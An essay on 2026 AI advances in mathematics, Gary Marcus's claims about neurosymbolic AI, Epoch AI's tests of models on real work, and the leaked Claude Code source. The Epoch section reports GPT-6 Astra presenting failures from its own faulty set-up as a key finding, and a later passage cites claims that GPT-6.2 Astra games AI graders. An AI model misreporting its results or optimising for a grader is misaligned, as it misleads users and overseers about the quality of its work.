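Three months later an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Place n points on a plane and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible count grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+e), where the extra exponent e shrinks to zero as n grows. The model showed that it does not always shrink. For some fixed d above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with more than n^(1+d) such pairs. The mathematician Noga Alon,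 in a comment on OpenAI's website, called the result surprising and said that the proof made elegant use of algebraic number theory, a different branch of mathematics. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A map that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output is a counterexample. Checking one takes only routine algebra, so Lean isn't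 needed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

OpenAI followed in August with ten results on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, including new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. According to a company statement quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of computing at the prices OpenAI charges customers. People then prepared manuscripts with the model's help before the model translated each argument into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a Lean certificate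 lets readers rely on Lean's small core program instead of trusting the model. Somebody still has to check whether the formal statement expresses the original problem.

This comes close to the proof-translation task in Marcus's 2022 bet, except that Astra was translating arguments it had found itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also helped show in September that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The previous bound was 240, which Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced from 246.

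On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from across most broad areas of mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimated that each took about three hours of the computing behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. Most were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

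OpenAI published three more results on 26 October, including a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at a single moment, as light does at the focus of a lens. The conjecture says that they cannot stay that sharp for long, so the focusing is much milder when averaged over time. A proof in every dimension also settles the Kakeya and restriction conjectures, two other central problems of analysis. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company's model found the proof on 18 October and a Lean version followed the next day. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that the key to the proof was a newly constructed differential equation.

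Another result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The hypothesis concerns logical formulas with n true-or-false variables and clauses of at most three terms. The hypothesis was that finding out whether some choice of values makes such a formula true takes, in the worst case, at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI also formalized this disproof in Lean. The third result was a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Experts were still reviewing the proof when OpenAI released it, Yang Liang reported. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

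A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November 2026. On 21 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted a claim that Anthropic's Claude had been used to produce a Lean proof, and left discussion of it to the following week. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

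### Marcus's objection

The day after OpenAI released the 372 results, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had not described its procedure or the model's architecture, training or failure rate. He wrote that the new system might be a real step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a person. Or OpenAI might have made clever use of Lean and machine-generated training data in a field where answers can be checked, and the method might not carry over to anything else.

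Marcus asked whether the model had written each proof in full before Lean checked it, or had revised it using Lean's feedback. The answer is important to his dispute with LeCun. If the model kept trying steps until Lean accepted one, the symbolic checker did part of the reasoning, as it did in AlphaProof. If Lean only checked a finished proof, the network had already done the reasoning.

For the August results and the local smoothing proof, the arguments came before Lean was used. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the October results had a complete Lean certificate, so Lean cannot have verified the other proofs in full. This makes clever use of Lean a less likely explanation, at least for how the proofs were found. It does not rule out the use of other software along the way, or of Lean-checked proofs in training.

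The failure rate is now known. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly 9% of them. But Marcus was mostly right about disclosure, since OpenAI released its prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten proofs.

Marcus's 2024 comparison with a multiplication table was wrong, because a table of stored answers can't contain the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the papers could do all sorts of new things with them. Marcus can still argue that the ability to solve such problems is confined to mathematics.

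### Work without an answer key

A month earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) had called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but suspected that it would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and do best where answers can be verified. OpenAI's own scores fit this prediction. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, though, because one test may be harder. Astra also more than doubled the 18.1% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on AutomationBench.

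Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to a human employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

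In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In general, the models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that took judgment.

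Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

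A model can do outstanding mathematics and still be a poor researcher, partly because failed attempts do less harm in mathematics. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If a checker can pick out the successful attempt, even an unreliable model can be very productive. Nobody has such a checker for a research plan or a chart, so the user gets whatever the model produces. OpenAI could omit the problems its model failed to solve from its October release, but an employer can't ignore nine bad reports out of ten.

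Training adds to the gap, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer. If the score measures only part of what people want, the model learns to maximize the score. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

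Epoch's results support Marcus's doubts about generality, but they fit his explanation less well. He attributed unreliability to a lack of symbol manipulation, but a model that can prove the local smoothing conjecture hardly lacks that ability. A cluttered chart reflects poor taste, while mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery is closer to the poor grasp of causes that Marcus has long criticized. Even that mistake is very different from the errors in multiplication and word order that he listed in 2022.

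The gap is also shrinking. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human evaluators judge AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from its own test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

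## Marcus's claims of vindication and the design of deployed systems

Many recent language models can search the web or run programs. Marcus regards this as proof that he was right about hybrids, and he argues this in two essays. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025) discusses language models that use outside software, and *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026) discusses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Both essays are relevant mainly to the hybrid claim, since they are about how companies build working products.

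### Code Interpreter and Grok 4

OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter in 2023. It lets a language model write a short Python program. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the output before continuing its answer.

Marcus reproduces part of a program that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote to draw 60 pieces of fruit. The program has variables for 6 rows, 10 columns, a radius of 45 and a gap of 25, and it computes the width of the picture as columns × (2 × radius + gap) + gap. Python fills in the numbers and gets 1,175, and this calculation is symbol manipulation in Marcus's sense.

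Marcus adds informal tests of his own. ChatGPT, apparently working without Code Interpreter, produced a crossword grid that contained the word "RCRCT", while o3 built proper grids by running code. He also cites Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, in which the models could not use code.

But his main evidence is a chart that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed when it launched its model Grok 4. The chart gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in subjects from classics to quantum chemistry, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Marcus saw that without tools, the scores seemed to level off as xAI used more computing power for training, and that with tools they were much higher. He called the chart one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen.

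Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives Grok 4's figures, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* adds those for two rivals.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| o3 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 3.9 |

A gain of 13 points is large, but it is hard to say how much of it came from symbol manipulation. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the tools were Python and the internet. Looking up an obscure fact is different from computing an answer, and xAI gave no score for Python alone.

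The gains also varied a lot. Grok 4 without tools slightly outscored o3 with them, so access to tools can't be the whole explanation. xAI had trained Grok 4 to use its tools through reinforcement learning, in a training run that used over ten times as much computing power as before, and reported "smooth performance gains". That seems to conflict with Marcus's view that scaling had run its course. As he noted, the chart's horizontal axis had no clear units, which makes it difficult to judge how quickly the scores were levelling off.

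Even a gain that came entirely from Python would show only that Python helps, not that the network can't reason without it, any more than better marks with a calculator show that a student can't do algebra. Later that month, OpenAI's experimental model performed at gold-medal level on the Mathematical Olympiad without tools. The Hanoi puzzle is better evidence for Marcus because the models failed at a task that a program does perfectly.

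Code still helps in 2026, and with more than arithmetic. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) reports that coding agents, which inspect an image and write a program to draw the solution, are better at visual reasoning than models that generate video.

Marcus qualified his claim of vindication in July 2025. "Bolting code interpreters onto LLMs has value," he wrote, but whether it leads to AGI "is a different matter". He expected AGI to need much closer integration, and suspected that leaving language models at the core might be a mistake. He also noted that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1, despite its tools. These caveats are consistent with what he wrote in 2022, that building hybrids was not as simple as adding a module. They also weaken his claim, because if an interpreter is only bolted onto a language model, its success is weak evidence for the integrated systems he had in mind.

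### The leaked source of Claude Code

Nine months later Marcus was much less careful. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including an internal debugging file in a routine update. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) noted that this was the second such leak in just over a year.

Marcus wrote that the leak proved his point. He said that the centre of Claude Code was "a 3,167 line kernel called print.ts", and that it did pattern matching in the style of classical symbolic AI. He described it as largely one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 points where the program branches depending on a condition and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and called this a "massive vindication".

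The numbers match those in *The Snake That Ate Itself*, an article about bad engineering that Marcus shared with his readers. The article presents them as an embarrassment. The 3,167 lines are a single function inside print.ts. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, whose list the article repeats, found that the function contained the agent's run loop and code for handling interrupt signals, limiting the rate of requests, logging in to Amazon's cloud, loading plugins and switching models. The commenter thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules. Much of this is routine code that a large program needs whether or not it involves AI, and putting so much of it in one function would be expected to produce a high count of branch points.

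The article does describe some pattern matching, but in another file, userPromptKeywords.ts, which searches the user's messages for swear words and words like "horrible" to detect frustration. Marcus may have confused the two files. Either way, this search doesn't help the model write software.

The file print.ts is also not the centre of the product. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a layer-by-layer reading of the source, it handles the mode that runs without a user at the keyboard, which Anthropic offers for scripts and automated pipelines. A programmer who types requests into a terminal normally uses other code. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* places the core loop for both modes in query.ts, and *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) also identifies that 1,729-line file as the heart of the system.

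The loop in query.ts shortens the conversation if it is too long, then sends it to the language model with a list of available tools. The model replies with text, requests to use tools (such as reading a file or running a test), or both. The program checks each request against its permission rules, carries it out if allowed, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop normally stops when the model replies without requesting a tool. The model's output therefore determines each next step, subject to the program's permission.

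Some of this is symbolic, and it includes examples that support the hybrid claim much better than the giant function Marcus chose. Before Claude Code runs a command on the user's computer, it parses the command into a tree and checks each part separately against the rules, so it blocks a forbidden deletion even when the rest of the line is harmless. Users can also require all tests to pass before the model stops. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries again, so ordinary software catches mistakes that the model missed.

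The leaked code can't show that Claude Code owes its success to symbols rather than to a better model. Testing that would require running the same model in several harnesses (a harness is the ordinary program that runs a language model in a loop and executes its tool calls) and several models in the same harness, and the leaked code contains no such comparison. The harness alone can't explain the success, because GPT-2 would accomplish almost nothing in it.

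In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues examined the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming, and found that those with more sophisticated loops did not score better on benchmarks. One of the eleven, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a harness of roughly 100 lines and a single tool, the command line. Its reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was over 74% in spring 2026, against 72.7% for Claude Code and 77.6% for OpenHands, which has a far more elaborate loop. The developers measured these scores themselves, using different models, so the ranking means little, but the scores do show that an agent with a very small harness can perform respectably. Most of the code in the large products handles safety, the user interface and add-ons. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype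 whose central loop takes only 18 lines.

Marcus can reasonably reply that even the smallest of these harnesses gives the model a command line, and through it every program on the computer, so the comparison shows only that a model can do without thousands of lines of conditionals. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment in which another group started with a command-line-only harness and improved it automatically until it scored 71.9% on the same benchmark. The gains came from the tools, long-term memory and the software connecting them to the model, while changes to the written instructions did not help on their own. Harness design therefore matters, though much of the benefit seems to come from a few simple parts.

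Line counts from Claude Code are weaker evidence for Marcus's claims than they appear, because the codebase doesn't include the language model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis according to which about 1.6% of the codebase is AI decision logic and the other 98.4% is harness. The model consists of numerical settings on Anthropic's servers, so counting lines of code cannot measure how much of the work it does.

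Boris Cherny, Anthropic's lead engineer on Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that the tool had produced all of his contributions to its own code over the previous thirty days, about 40,000 added lines. *The Snake That Ate Itself* blames the state of the code on this practice. Marcus presents print.ts as Anthropic's engineers falling back on classical methods because they couldn't trust a language model. But if Cherny's account holds for the rest of the code, the engineers trusted a language model enough to let it write the symbolic code.

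### Built in or learned

In July 2025 Marcus wrote that, with Code Interpreter, companies were "innately building in that capacity, rather than learning it". This is true of the interpreter, because people designed Python and connected it to the model, and training the model does not change how Python adds two numbers.

Using the interpreter is a different skill, and models learn it. A language model begins training with no knowledge of Python and learns it from examples. xAI then used rewards to teach Grok 4 when to run code or search the web, and the model writes its own search queries. In 2021, before the Noema exchange, OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to search the web and follow links, partly by having it imitate people doing the same. Language models that used tools already existed when Marcus made his forecast, so their later success was less surprising than the word "accidentally"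 in his title suggests.

Agents with similar tools can use them very differently. In the tests for *Solve Vision with Code*, Claude Code checked in 94% of tasks the picture its program had drawn, while OpenAI's Codex did so in under 14%. Each agent behaved similarly across five categories of task. The difference could come from the models' training or the instructions in their harnesses.

All this fits Browning and LeCun's view of symbols as a cultural invention that learners pick up. A child who learns to use a calculator doesn't show that arithmetic is innate, but doesn't refute that claim either, because the calculator does the arithmetic. Similarly, a network that can solve the Tower of Hanoi by running Python code never has to learn to carry out 255 moves without error, and its success with Python doesn't show whether it could.

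Browning and LeCun's warning about built-in modules has held up less well. A language model with a Python interpreter is a hybrid even in their narrow sense, but the bottleneck they feared hasn't appeared, because the model doesn't have to use Python. Their argument was about compulsory modules, so it has little force here.

Marcus also believes that most modern models train partly on examples generated by symbolic rules, and says that the Chinese company DeepSeek has acknowledged doing this. He considers this a departure from the original idea of deep learning, in which a system learned from data that people had produced naturally. But a network trained on such data still learns the rules from examples, which is closer to what Browning and LeCun expected than to what Marcus did. He had thought that networks were unlikely to acquire symbol manipulation that way.

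### What counts as neurosymbolic

Marcus's 2022 definition of a hybrid was already broad enough to cover these products, so he did not stretch the word "neurosymbolic" later to fit them. Others use the word the same way. Marcus quotes the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who wrote that a language model combined with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic, as AlphaGo was, and that these definitions are universally accepted.

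He also had real opponents. Geoffrey Hinton told a workshop at Stanford in 2015 that using symbols in AI was as mistaken as believing in the luminiferous aether, the substance physicists once thought light needed in order to travel. In 2018, again according to Marcus, Hinton told a G7 audience that combining neural networks with symbolic systems was like adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could build an electric car. He added that recent progress had come from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus's claim of vindication is strongest against Hinton, who rejected hybrids outright, because Code Interpreter does put a program inside and it works. The claim is weaker against LeCun, who disagreed with Marcus in 2022 about where symbols should come from.

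Scientific American reported that LeCun has since called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The same article quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who thinks that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Sutton is best known for arguing that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. His objection would clearly apply to a function with 486 hand-arranged branch points, but much less to a model that writes its own programs and has learned through rewards when to run them.

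The broad definition excludes almost nothing. Marcus calls GPT-2 a pure language model but suspects that GPT-4 was not one, because its safety filters may have included some symbolic rules. But GPT-2 also needs ordinary software to produce a sentence. A program splits the user's text into pieces, gets the network's probabilities for the next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. That is also a deterministic loop around a neural network. If any surrounding program makes a system a hybrid, nobody has ever used a pure language model, and the hybrid claim could not have failed. Under this definition, Browning and LeCun were right in 2022 to dismiss the question of what counts as a hybrid as "semantics".

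*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, offers a stricter definition of a hybrid, in which neural networks are integrated with symbolic reasoning. Code that logs in to a cloud service or searches for swear words does no reasoning in this sense, but Python code does when it works out an answer the model needs. Claude Code is still a hybrid under this definition because of the programs the model writes and runs, while print.ts contributes little to that classification.

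The hybrids that companies built also divide the work differently from those Marcus proposed. In a 2018 passage that he quotes in his own defence, he suggested using deep learning for perception and symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. In today's coding agents, the language model handles most of the inference and abstraction when it finds the fault in a program, plans a repair and writes it. The symbolic software executes the result exactly, checks it and enforces the rules. Marcus was right that the combination would be useful, but LeCun and Hinton can fairly reply that the neural network does the work he had reserved for symbols.

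When somebody on X asked Marcus why he saw the use of harnesses as a failure by AI companies, he replied that he didn't and referred to both essays. His position is consistent, but it creates a problem for his June 2026 prediction that a neurosymbolic successor will overtake language models. By his own account Claude Code was already neurosymbolic, so in the broad sense the successor had arrived before he predicted it. The prediction has content only if it means a system without a language model at its core, the kind of design he had hinted at in July 2025. All eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues analyzed are built around a language model. Marcus's similar forecast in July 2024 that generative AI, and ChatGPT in particular, "will soon flame out" has not gone well. Companies have instead kept their language models and given them more tools.
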